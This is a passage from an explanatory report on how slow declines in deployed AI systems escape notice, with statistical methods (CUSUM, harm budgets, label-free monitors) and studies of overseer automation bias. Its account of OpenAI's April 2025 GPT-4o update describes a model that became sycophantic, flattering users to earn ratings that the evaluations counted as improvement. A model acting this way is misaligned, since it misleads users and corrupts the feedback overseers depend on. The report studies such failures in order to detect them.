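| "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite position) on the GPS display | No, but they reported the fault correctly | No officer noticed them before the grounding |
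| Loran-C, a radio navigation system using stations on land | Yes | It was working, but officers treated it as a backup |
| Depth alarm | Yes | It was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 |
| First buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | Yes | The chief officer mistook another buoy, about 15 miles away from it, for this one |
| Second buoy | Yes | The second officer did not see it but told the captain otherwise |
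| Lookouts | Yes | They reported unexpected lights and, later, blue and white water ahead; the second officer took no action |

The officers relied mainly on checks that all used the GPS receiver's data. The chief officer testified to comparing the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and finding them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the ship's real position, which was probably more than 10 miles from its GPS position by then. The NTSB concluded that the crew had not been deliberately cross-checking the GPS against Loran-C.

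When sound independent evidence conflicted with the faulty display, the officers believed the display. The second officer explained the false report about the buoy partly by saying that the GPS showed the ship on track.

At about 22:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly. The second officer immediately switched to manual steering. The takeover worked, but it didn't help because the officer did not know where the ship was. The captain ran to the bridge, saw Nantucket on the radar and ordered a hard right turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. The NTSB estimated that a correctly set depth alarm might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, instead of 5.

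A trusted reference for an AI model can fail in the same way if it depends on the model. Suppose auditors compare the claims model's decisions with those of staff who saw the model's recommendation first. If the model drifts and the staff follow it, their decisions will still match. To detect the drift, the auditors would need decisions from people who had not seen the recommendation.

### Errors scatter and resemble normal variation

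In its September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described a routing error that at first affected only 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 and overlapped with two other faults. It described three more faults in April 2026, after complaints about Claude Code.

| Fault | What users could notice | Time until the fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | 30 days |
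| 2025: a server setting was wrong | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English text, or obvious errors in code | 8 days |
| 2025: a compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word | Inconsistent quality | About 10 days for one model and 18 for another |
| 2026: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons | Less intelligent answers | 34 days |
| 2026: a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
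| 2026: an instruction to keep answers short | Worse code | 4 days |

The 2025 routing error affected far more people than its share of requests suggests. Anthropic reported that about 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users had much more trouble than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. On Amazon's cloud platform, the misrouted share of requests never exceeded 0.18%. Users could therefore disagree about whether anything was wrong, even if they all described their own experience accurately.

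Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began. By then it had fixed or reversed several of the faults.

#### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and tried the change on a small group of users. It admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A small fault is hard to see in a noisy score. Suppose an evaluation sends 1,000 questions through the same servers as ordinary requests, and the model normally answers 80% correctly. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, 8 questions go to the wrong servers. Even if the model got all 8 wrong, its score would fall by less than 1 percentage point, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points.

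Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, which raised its scores and hid the fault, much as the autopilot's corrections hid the ice. Similarly, a workaround from December 2024 masked the compiler bug for eight months, until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then came and went depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on.

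Complaints, the other source of evidence, increased sharply on 29 August, the day of the routine change that made the routing error worse, but the company did not immediately connect the two. Rules protecting users' privacy also made it harder to find examples of the fault, because they limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

#### The same problem in 2026

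In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. About six months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. Anthropic explains that two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, had made a reasoning bug hard to reproduce. It now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public uses. An instruction to keep answers short had also passed several weeks of internal tests, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop.

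The lower reasoning setting is a different case because Anthropic knew about the decline. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged this a good trade. It reversed the decision after users objected. Better detection would not have prevented the disagreement, because nobody had decided beforehand how much quality loss was acceptable.

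Some people outside the company considered the decline serious. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

### The measure improves while the system gets worse

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was an abrupt change, but its faults were hard to detect because users liked them. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of response more likely than others. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could reward flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy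 in check.

In the trial before the launch, the company measured users' ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used the product. The good results were therefore based partly on the same kind of rating used in training. If a model learns to win approval by flattering people, a test that measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement.

None of the automated evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made them part of its launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users.

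The only remaining warning was the expert testers' sense that something was slightly off. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' vague concerns and released the update. It reversed the update about five days after the rollout began, and later called the release the wrong decision.

OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the user tests look good. It also admitted it had not announced the update properly, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who do not know a model has changed have less reason to suspect it when its answers seem odd.

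A claims model could go wrong in the same way if it began to pay claims that it should have sent to a clinician. Patients would wait less, complaints would fall and the company's service figures would improve, so an overseer who investigated only bad news would never look into it.

### Do hidden failures make correction harder?

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that failures of this kind are plausible, distributed and extended over time, and that they also "degrade correction" by weakening the people and institutions that would have caught the errors. Their perspective paper proposes a framework and does not estimate how often this happens.

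To support the claim, a case has to show that the system or its failure left people less able to catch errors than they would otherwise have been. Showing that the system evaded a check is not enough. A burglar who climbs through an unlocked window, for example, evades the alarm on the door without weakening it.

The *Royal Majesty* case is the clearest evidence. When the GPS receiver lost its signal, the position alarm was also effectively disabled, because it no longer had an independent position to compare. The system had probably weakened the crew's habit of checking other sources long before that. The NTSB suggested that after more than three years of reliable GPS, the officers may have believed they no longer needed a second source. Kasneci and Kasneci call this pattern "calibration debt", in which people's reliance on a system grows faster than the evidence justifies. Here the debt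 came from years of good performance rather than from the failure. Poor training also contributed.

The GPT-4o update partly supports the claim. OpenAI uses user ratings to help correct its models. The update gave those ratings more influence and also produced responses that could earn undeserved approval, so the ratings began to reinforce the error. Other means of correction still worked, as staff monitoring feedback and early use noticed the problem within days and reversed the update.

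In the Comair accident, the autopilot's corrections removed early signs of trouble, and it returned control when the aircraft was already close to a stall, which reduced the crew's chance of recovery. The wider system for correcting problems had also failed, but there is little sign that it failed because the problems were hidden. Six earlier incidents had led to a seminar, tests and a revised flight manual that told pilots to switch on the de-icing boots at the first sign of ice. Comair did not adopt the revision because it feared that using the boots too early would let ice form a shell around them. The FAA did not make the revision mandatory, and its offices did not pass it on to the staff who supervised the airline. A more obvious fault might have prompted action despite these failures of communication and judgement.

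The Claude incidents support the claim least. The evaluations were already too noisy, and the privacy rules already in place, before the faults began. The overlapping faults made complaints harder to interpret for some weeks, but Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the causes in both years. Lost trust could do more lasting damage. Fortune reported that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response. People who feel ignored may stop reporting problems, although there is no evidence yet that these users did.

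These four cases cannot show how common the effect is, because somebody eventually noticed and investigated each one. A failure that completely destroyed the means of correction might never be reported.

An organisation could still test the claim on its own system. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each case, how many seeded faults (errors inserted on purpose) they catch, and what share of seriously wrong outputs they correct before anyone acts on them. If reviewers of the claims model caught 60% of seeded faults in January and 40% of equally difficult ones in June, their ability to correct the model would have declined, whether through lost skill, lack of time or misplaced trust. The share of outputs they approve unchanged would not show whether they can still correct the model, because a high figure can mean either that the model is good or that nobody is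 really checking.

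## How long it takes to detect a slow decline

To notice that a claims model has started misrouting 3% of claims instead of 2%, someone has to check a sample of decisions against a trusted reference, count the errors and decide when there are too many to attribute to chance. Statisticians call this sequential change detection. Their results can be used to calculate the detection delay, the number of cases or the time between the start of a change and the alarm. When a system degrades gradually, testers can use that alarm as the recognition point that a takeover test would otherwise lack.

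### The CUSUM procedure

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page developed for factory quality control. It accumulates evidence from case to case. A simpler chart compares each new count with a fixed limit, but Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that it performs badly on small changes because it ignores earlier counts.

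To watch for a rise from 2% to 3%, a reviewer keeps a running total that starts at zero, and updates it after each checked claim:

1. If the model was wrong, add 0.405.
2. If the model was right, subtract 0.0103.
3. If the total is now below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the total has reached the threshold, raise the alarm.

Each score measures how well a result fits the new error rate compared with the old one. An error is 1.5 times as likely at 3% as at 2%, so it scores the natural logarithm (ln) of 1.5, which is 0.405. A correct decision is slightly less likely at 3%, so it scores ln(0.97/0.98), which is −0.0103.

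It takes about 40 correct decisions to cancel one error. At an error rate of 2%, errors come once in 50 claims on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero, but at 3% they come once in 33 and the total climbs. Without the reset in step 3, years of good performance would build up a large negative total, which the errors from a new decline would have to cancel before the alarm could go off.

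### Trading false alarms against delay

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. In one of Xie and colleagues' simulations, the average of a noisy measurement rises by a tenth of its standard deviation after 500 readings, which is too little to see on a plot. CUSUM raises the alarm 60 readings after the change with a threshold of 2, but gives a false alarm at reading 112 with a threshold of 1.

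In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out the best possible trade. Lorden fixed the average number of cases between false alarms and looked for the method with the shortest average delay in the worst case. When false alarms are rare, no method can do better than this, and CUSUM achieves it:

*detection delay ≈ ln(average number of cases between false alarms) ÷ D*

Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, according to *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021). His proof assumes that the cases are independent and that the old and new behaviour are known.

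D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old, which measures how different the two look in the data. It equals the average score that a case adds once the change has happened. If the error rate goes from *p₀* to *p₁*, then

*D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))*

D is zero if nothing has changed. In the formula for the delay, each case supplies D units of evidence on average, and the alarm needs ln(cases between false alarms) units in total. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this to detecting when a language model begins to make things up. It estimates 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of one), so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the best possible detector needs about 1.3 tokens. When the claims model's error rate rises from 2% to 3%, each checked claim supplies only 0.0022 units.

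The logarithm makes false alarms fairly cheap to reduce. Making them ten times rarer adds only 2.3 units to the evidence required.

#### Choosing the settings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published a free tool called AIM-CU. According to its *AIM-CU documentation*, the tool chooses CUSUM settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the resulting detection delay. Such monitoring is still uncommon. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most AI systems used in radiology lack robust performance monitoring.

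A simulation by researchers at the FDA and elsewhere illustrates how much the settings matter. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) simulated a daily performance score that fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. One setting in their version of CUSUM is the "reference value", a daily deviation that the chart ignores. It is measured in standard deviations, as is the other setting.

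| Threshold | Reference value | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 27 days | 404 days |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4 | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5 | 1 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The reference value is usually half the shift the chart should catch. The score fell by 0.6 standard deviations, but a reference value of 1 suits a drop of 2 standard deviations, more than three times as large. By Lorden's formula, a well-tuned chart could match the false-alarm rate in the last row with a delay of about 61 days instead of 424. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how small a decline the monitor must catch.

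Default settings can also cause false alarms. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested several common detectors on simulated data. One, DDM, raised an alarm in 80% of the runs in which nothing changed, and no setting that Oda tried eliminated its false alarms.

### From 2% to 3%, and from 2% to 20%

Suppose the claims office accepts one false alarm per 100,000 checked claims and checks 1% of the model's 10,000 monthly decisions. The office then needs ln(100,000), or 11.5, units of evidence.

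| | Error rate rises to 3% | Error rate rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence per checked claim (D) | 0.0022 | 0.298 |
| Checked claims before the alarm | about 5,200 | about 39 |
| Decisions made in that time | 520,000 | 3,900 |
| Time | 52 months | 12 days |
| Excess errors before the alarm | about 5,200 | about 700 |

The smaller failure does more than seven times as much damage before anyone hears an alarm.

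These figures are conservative. Lorden's formula is a first approximation, and Liang and colleagues give a finer version that subtracts a constant from the logarithm, which makes a large difference for small shifts. A threshold of 11.5 guarantees that false alarms come no more often than once per 100,000 checks, but for the rise to 3% they would be hundreds of times rarer. If the office used simulation to find the threshold that gives exactly one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the delays would be about 1,900 and 29 checks by a standard approximation. The excess errors would fall to about 1,900 and 520. The rest of this section uses the threshold of 11.5 unless it states otherwise.

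The false-alarm rate was also a poor choice. At 100 checks a month, one false alarm per 100,000 checks means one every 83 years. An office that accepted one false alarm a year could detect the rise to 3% in roughly four months, after fewer than 400 excess errors. But if real declines happened once every five years, about five alarms in six would be false, and staff would need an easy way to investigate each alarm, such as checking another 1,000 claims.

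### Why small declines can do more harm

The reason lies in how D depends on the size of the shift. Call the rise in the error rate δ. D is zero when δ is zero, and it is positive for a shift in either direction, so zero is the bottom of a smooth curve. Near the bottom, such a curve rises with the square of the distance:

*D ≈ δ² / (2p₀(1 − p₀))*

Halving a small shift therefore cuts the evidence per case to about a quarter and makes the delay about four times as long. Each decision does half as much excess harm, but there are four times as many decisions, so the total doubles. If the office checks a share *s* of decisions and γ stands for the average number of checks between false alarms, then

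*excess errors before the alarm ≈ δ × ln γ / (s × D) ≈ 2p₀(1 − p₀) × ln γ / (s × δ)*

The total number of excess errors is approximately inversely proportional to the size of the shift. For the rise to 3%, this approximation gives 4,500, compared with 5,200 using the exact divergence. For a rise to 2.5%, the exact figure is 9,700.

The rule stops applying when the delay exceeds the system's working life. At 100 checks a month, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point would take more than 380 years to detect, but a model that the office replaces after five years would make only 600 excess errors. The most harmful rise is one that the monitor would detect just as the office replaces the model. For a model used for five years, that is a rise of about 0.9 points, which causes some 5,600 excess errors. Planners can therefore calculate the worst case for a monitoring plan without knowing how large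 the decline will be.

### The harm budget

For a slow decline, we replace the time budget with a harm budget, which is a cap on total excess harm. We can use the delay formula to calculate whether a monitoring plan would stay within the harm budget.

For a decline that starts suddenly and then stays constant, the harm is

*harm = c × δ × (ln γ / (s × D) + w)*

Here *c* is the harm from one excess error, measured in money, days of delayed treatment or another unit the organisation chooses. The variable *w* is the number of decisions made while people wait for correct answers to arrive or for someone to act on the alarm. The plan is acceptable if the result is within the budget.

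Suppose the office will accept up to 1,000 excess errors if the error rate rises to 3%, and needs two weeks after the alarm to stop the model. In those two weeks the model processes 5,000 claims and makes 50 excess errors, which leaves 950 before the alarm. To stay within that limit, the office must check about 5.5% of claims, or 550 a month instead of 100.

If the decline grows steadily, evidence arrives slowly at first and then faster. Liang and colleagues show that in this case the alarm comes, on average, when the accumulated divergence reaches ln γ. Suppose the error rate rises by *r* with each decision. After *t* decisions the shift is *r × t*, and adding up the squares of a steadily growing shift gives a total proportional to *t³*. Setting the accumulated evidence equal to ln γ gives the number of decisions before the alarm, *T*, and from it the harm:

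*T ≈ (6p₀(1 − p₀) × ln γ / (s × r²))^(1/3)*

*harm ≈ ½ × c × r × (T + w)²*

If the claims model's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each month and the office checks 1% of claims, the formula gives a delay of 24 months and 2,800 excess errors, not counting any waiting time. The exact divergence gives 26 months and 3,300 excess errors, with the error rate reaching 4.6% by then. Slower growth again does more harm, but the effect is weaker, since growth at one-eighth of the speed only doubles the excess errors. Extra checking also helps less. Halving the harm would take 2.8 times as many checks, compared with twice as many for a constant shift.

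Setting the size of the budget requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, because the formulas don't determine it. Nobody had made a judgement of this kind before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting.

### What makes detection slower

The calculation so far assumes that correct answers arrive immediately, that the decline affects all cases equally, and that the old error rate is known and stable. These assumptions often fail in practice.

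#### Answers that arrive late or never

A bank may not learn that a borrower has defaulted until months after granting the loan. If the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, it only postpones the alarm. Oda measured this with a monitor that normally detected a change after 1,300 cases. It took 2,300 cases when outcomes arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves for its own monitor that the false-alarm guarantee still holds under such delays.

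Waiting for correct answers does the most damage when the error rate has risen sharply. If the office waits three months for each correct answer, the model makes 30,000 more decisions before the alarm. Those decisions include 300 excess errors if the error rate has risen to 3%, and 5,400 if it has risen to 20%. The office can avoid this wait by paying staff to review a sample of claims immediately instead of relying on appeals, though their judgement may be less reliable than the eventual outcome.

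Missing answers are harder to deal with because they can bias the result. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that selection bias appears when the model's decision affects which answers arrive. If clinicians examine only the claims the model sends them, they will find claims it should have paid, but never the paid claims it should have sent to them. A rise in wrongly paid claims could therefore go undetected no matter how many of these answers arrive.

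The usual remedy is a random audit of the cases that nobody would otherwise examine. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that hospitals that let AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist have radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. When errors are rare, radiologists may have to read many X-rays to detect a decline. Suppose the AI misses something important in 1 of every 1,000 such X-rays and the rate doubles. If the alarm is set to allow one false alarm per 100,000 checks, radiologists would have to read about 30,000 X-rays before it signaled the change.

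*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls for research into methods that need fewer labeled cases, including active learning, which chooses the most informative cases to check. But if reviewers concentrate on cases where the model's confidence score is low, they may miss errors where the score is high.

#### A decline in one group

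Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 12% for the tenth of claims that come from rural clinics, and stays at 2% for the rest. The overall rate rises to 3%, and a monitor of the overall rate needs 5,200 checks to detect the increase, as before. A separate monitor for rural claims needs only about 96 rural checks, which the office would reach after about 960 checks in total.

Separate monitors therefore detect a concentrated decline much sooner. If the groups do not overlap, separate monitors don't increase the total number of false alarms, because each uses only its own share of the checks. But the office must know which groups to separate. A decline among claims for one drug would be spread across both the rural and the urban monitor. Small groups also get few checks. If a group makes up 0.5% of claims and the office checks 100 claims a month, it will check one from that group every two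 months on average. To check more of them, it must hire more reviewers or check fewer claims from everyone else.

#### Seasons

If winter claims are harder, the error rate may rise every January and fall every spring, and a monitor with a single baseline will raise false alarms in winter. Statisticians have methods for data that follow a regular cycle. In the claims office, the simplest version is to compare each January with earlier Januaries. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) extends these methods to less regular change.

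Comparing each month's error rate with the same month in earlier years requires a lot of past data. At 100 checks a month, last January's error rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, more than the one-point rise the office wants to detect. The office could instead use the worst season's rate as the baseline for the whole year. But if that rate is 2.5%, detecting a rise to 3% takes about 24,000 checks instead of 5,200.

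#### Baselines that follow the system

Companies often recalculate a baseline from recent data so that harmless changes do not keep setting off alarms. A slow decline then becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the error rate rises by a tenth of a point each month and a company compares each month with the average of the previous six. The difference stays at 0.35 points however long the decline lasts, even after the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. It would take nearly 40,000 checks for a difference that small to set off an alarm.

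Resetting a monitor after an alarm has a similar effect. Oda's monitor uses the data from after the change as its new reference. This is sensible if someone has corrected the fault or accepted the change, but otherwise the monitor will treat the worse performance as normal.

The remedy is to keep the original baseline alongside any updated one, and to require a person to approve and record each change to it. Legitimate changes will then trigger more alarms, which take work to explain. The original baseline also has to be accurate. Prathapan and colleagues note that CUSUM needs an initial period in which the system is working normally. The office would have to check about 20,000 claims to estimate an error rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

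#### Many monitors at once

An organisation that follows these remedies may end up with dozens of monitors on the same cases, for different groups, seasons and types of error. If 50 monitors each give one false alarm per 100,000 checks, together they give about one per 2,000. Restoring the original rate requires making each monitor's false alarms 50 times rarer. Because the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, it rises from 11.5 to 15.4 units, and the delay in detecting the rise to 3% goes from 5,200 checks to about 7,000.

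Dashboards that run a separate statistical test on each of a model's inputs need the same correction. With 20 independent inputs and a 5% chance of a false alert on each, 64% of reports would contain at least one false alert.

### Monitors that need no correct answers

Correct answers, or "labels", are expensive to obtain, so companies also use label-free monitors, which work without them. Some compare new inputs with old ones. Others track the model's outputs, its stated confidence, or how often several versions of it disagree. These monitors can check every case cheaply, but their alarms don't reliably indicate a loss of accuracy.

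#### The change they cannot detect

Suppose an insurer decides that clinicians must now review a treatment that the model has always approved. The claims look the same and the model still approves them, but it should now refer them to a clinician. A label-free monitor uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can't detect this error.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this with simulated changes to loan data. When only the record of who defaulted changed, every label-free measure stayed at its baseline in every period. Label-free measures don't use that record, so a better monitor of the same kind would not help. This limitation matters most when someone is trying to avoid detection. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically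 ordinary.

Oda's simulations show the same limit. A detector that compared only inputs found changes in the inputs within 1,000 cases, but missed every change that affected only the relation between inputs and correct answers. Oda's own monitor, which also uses correct answers, found all the changes without a false alarm, usually after 500 to 1,650 cases. This result comes from only 40 simulated runs, so the monitor's true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

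Some methods estimate the model's current accuracy without new answers, for example by giving more weight to old, checked cases that resemble today's inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these methods commonly assume the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. Even when the assumption holds, the estimates can be rough. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports one set of results on a standard image benchmark in which estimates that took the model's confidence at face value were wrong by about 40 percentage points on average. The best correction reduced the error to 8.5 points, which is still far too large to reveal a rise from 2% to 3%.

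#### Alarms when accuracy falls

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight label-free detectors on three datasets where accuracy was known to have fallen. The table shows the share of trials in which each of four detectors raised an alarm after 50 cases. The intended false-alarm rate was 10%.

| Detector | Heart disease records from other hospitals | New photographs of familiar objects (CIFAR-10.1) | Tissue slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17) |
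|---|---|---|---|
| CTST: a classifier tries to tell new inputs from old | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD-D: a statistical distance between new and old inputs | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron: disagreement between models | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M: disagreement between variants of one model | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The best detector on the heart records was almost useless on the photographs, where it raised fewer alarms than the intended false-alarm rate would produce by chance. The two disagreement methods were more consistent, although the results of D3M, developed by Nguyen and colleagues, varied widely between runs on the heart records. All three tests involved an abrupt move to different data, so they provide little evidence of how well the detectors would catch a decline that grows over months.

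The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then ran it on records from later six-month periods. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other detectors. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients from other age groups, accuracy fell clearly and all the detectors raised alarms.

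#### Alarms when accuracy does not fall

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor's alarms indicate harm. They used two public models that detect disease in chest X-rays and altered the images in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur. A monitor of the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of five of the models' outputs did so in 52%.

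The researchers then changed each model's internal representation without changing any of its 18 outputs, so the change could not have affected any diagnosis. The first monitor still raised an alarm in all six tests, while the output monitor raised none.

Badea and colleagues also asked which signals predict the size of the harm. When they measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, the best predictor was the average shift in the model's predicted probabilities. Its error was less than half that of guessing the average harm. But when they measured harm by how well the model ranks patients by risk, or by its yes-or-no decisions, the same signal did worse than guessing the average. The original models also performed below the researchers' own quality limit on these images. In two further models that passed a separate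 quality check, internal alarms again went off without any change in outputs.

An overseer who receives a label-free alarm knows that something has changed and has good reason to check more cases. If there is no alarm, the overseer still cannot conclude that accuracy has held up. A stress test before launch can reveal some of the declines that a monitor would miss, but it covers only the changes that someone has thought to simulate. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulator from a survey on mental health in the technology industry, then weakened or strengthened chosen relationships step by step until a classifier's performance fell below a set limit. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, they report that this exposed weaknesses that standard monitors did not detect.

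#### Adding a few correct answers

Label-free data is more useful when combined with a few correct answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess the answers to unchecked cases, then corrects the bias in those guesses using the few checked cases. Its false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how poor the second model is.

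The method was tested on an image classifier by gradually adding more noise to the pictures. At each step, the monitor received one image with a correct answer and 15 without. The classifier's average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the correct answers did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no correct answers never raised an alarm.

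In a second test, the researchers gave a language model questions that became too hard for it from step 200. Its average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using correct answers alone did so at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as a stronger second model, the alarm came at about step 450. Using the unchecked cases shortened the delay by between an eighth and a fifth in the main comparisons. These monitors were set to allow a false-alarm probability of up to 25% over the whole run, and a stricter limit on false alarms would have made all of them slower.

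## Whether the overseer can still recognise a failure and take over

A statistical alarm helps only if someone believes it and staff can do the work once the system stops. Many organisations have no such alarm and rely on overseers to notice problems while reviewing individual outputs. To verify that humans can take over, a tester has to find out which problems overseers can detect and whether they can still do the system's task.

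### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse how people spot faults. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, passing it is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to AI. It separates an overseer's sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, the general readiness to flag any output.

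Psychologists write sensitivity as d′:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of misrouted claims and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.9. If managers complain about false alarms and the reviewer starts flagging fewer claims, the false alarm rate might fall to 1%. The hit rate would then drop to 33%, although d′ would still be 1.9. A tester who counted only hits would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become less skilled.

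Rare faults have a similar effect. When 2% of claims are misrouted, correct claims are 49 times as common. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, should therefore flag a claim only if what they see is at least 49 times as likely in a misrouted claim as in a correct one. With a d′ of 1.9, this rule catches about 14% of the misrouted claims. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule catches about 54%. Even a fully attentive reviewer may therefore miss most faults unless the organisation makes clear how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

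Real reviewers also get tired, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes people as bad at long passive monitoring because they cannot stay vigilant. It lists three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and overseers must notice them and interpret them correctly.

When a system degrades gradually, the person reviewing cases often lacks the cues to notice. In 1,000 claims with a 2% error rate, the reviewer in the example flags about 12 misrouted claims and 49 correct ones, 61 in all. If the error rate rises to 3%, the total rises to 66 or 67. The total typically varies by seven or eight by chance alone, so the reviewer has no reason to notice the rise.

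Hospitals had trouble recognising the failure of a model that performed badly from the start. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses could not judge the model's overall accuracy because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

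*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into layers. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift across many patients. A tester should ask which of them the organisation expects to recognise a decline, because timing the radiologist's responses would not show whether anyone would notice a decline that only the safety officer can see.

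### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of this bias.

The clearest measurement Sánchez found comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

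| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The percentages may not apply in a clinic, because the AI was simulated, no patient depended on the ratings, and real systems are wrong far less often. Rarer errors could make radiologists better or worse at catching them, though a radiologist who sees two wrong suggestions in a hundred has much less reason to become suspicious than one who sees three in ten.

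In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is the closer parallel to a claims model that stops referring claims it should refer, because in both cases the overseer gets no prompt to look again.

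Training may not be enough to protect overseers from an AI's errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Half of the doctors received suggestions containing serious, deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

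### Do people lose the skill they need for takeover?

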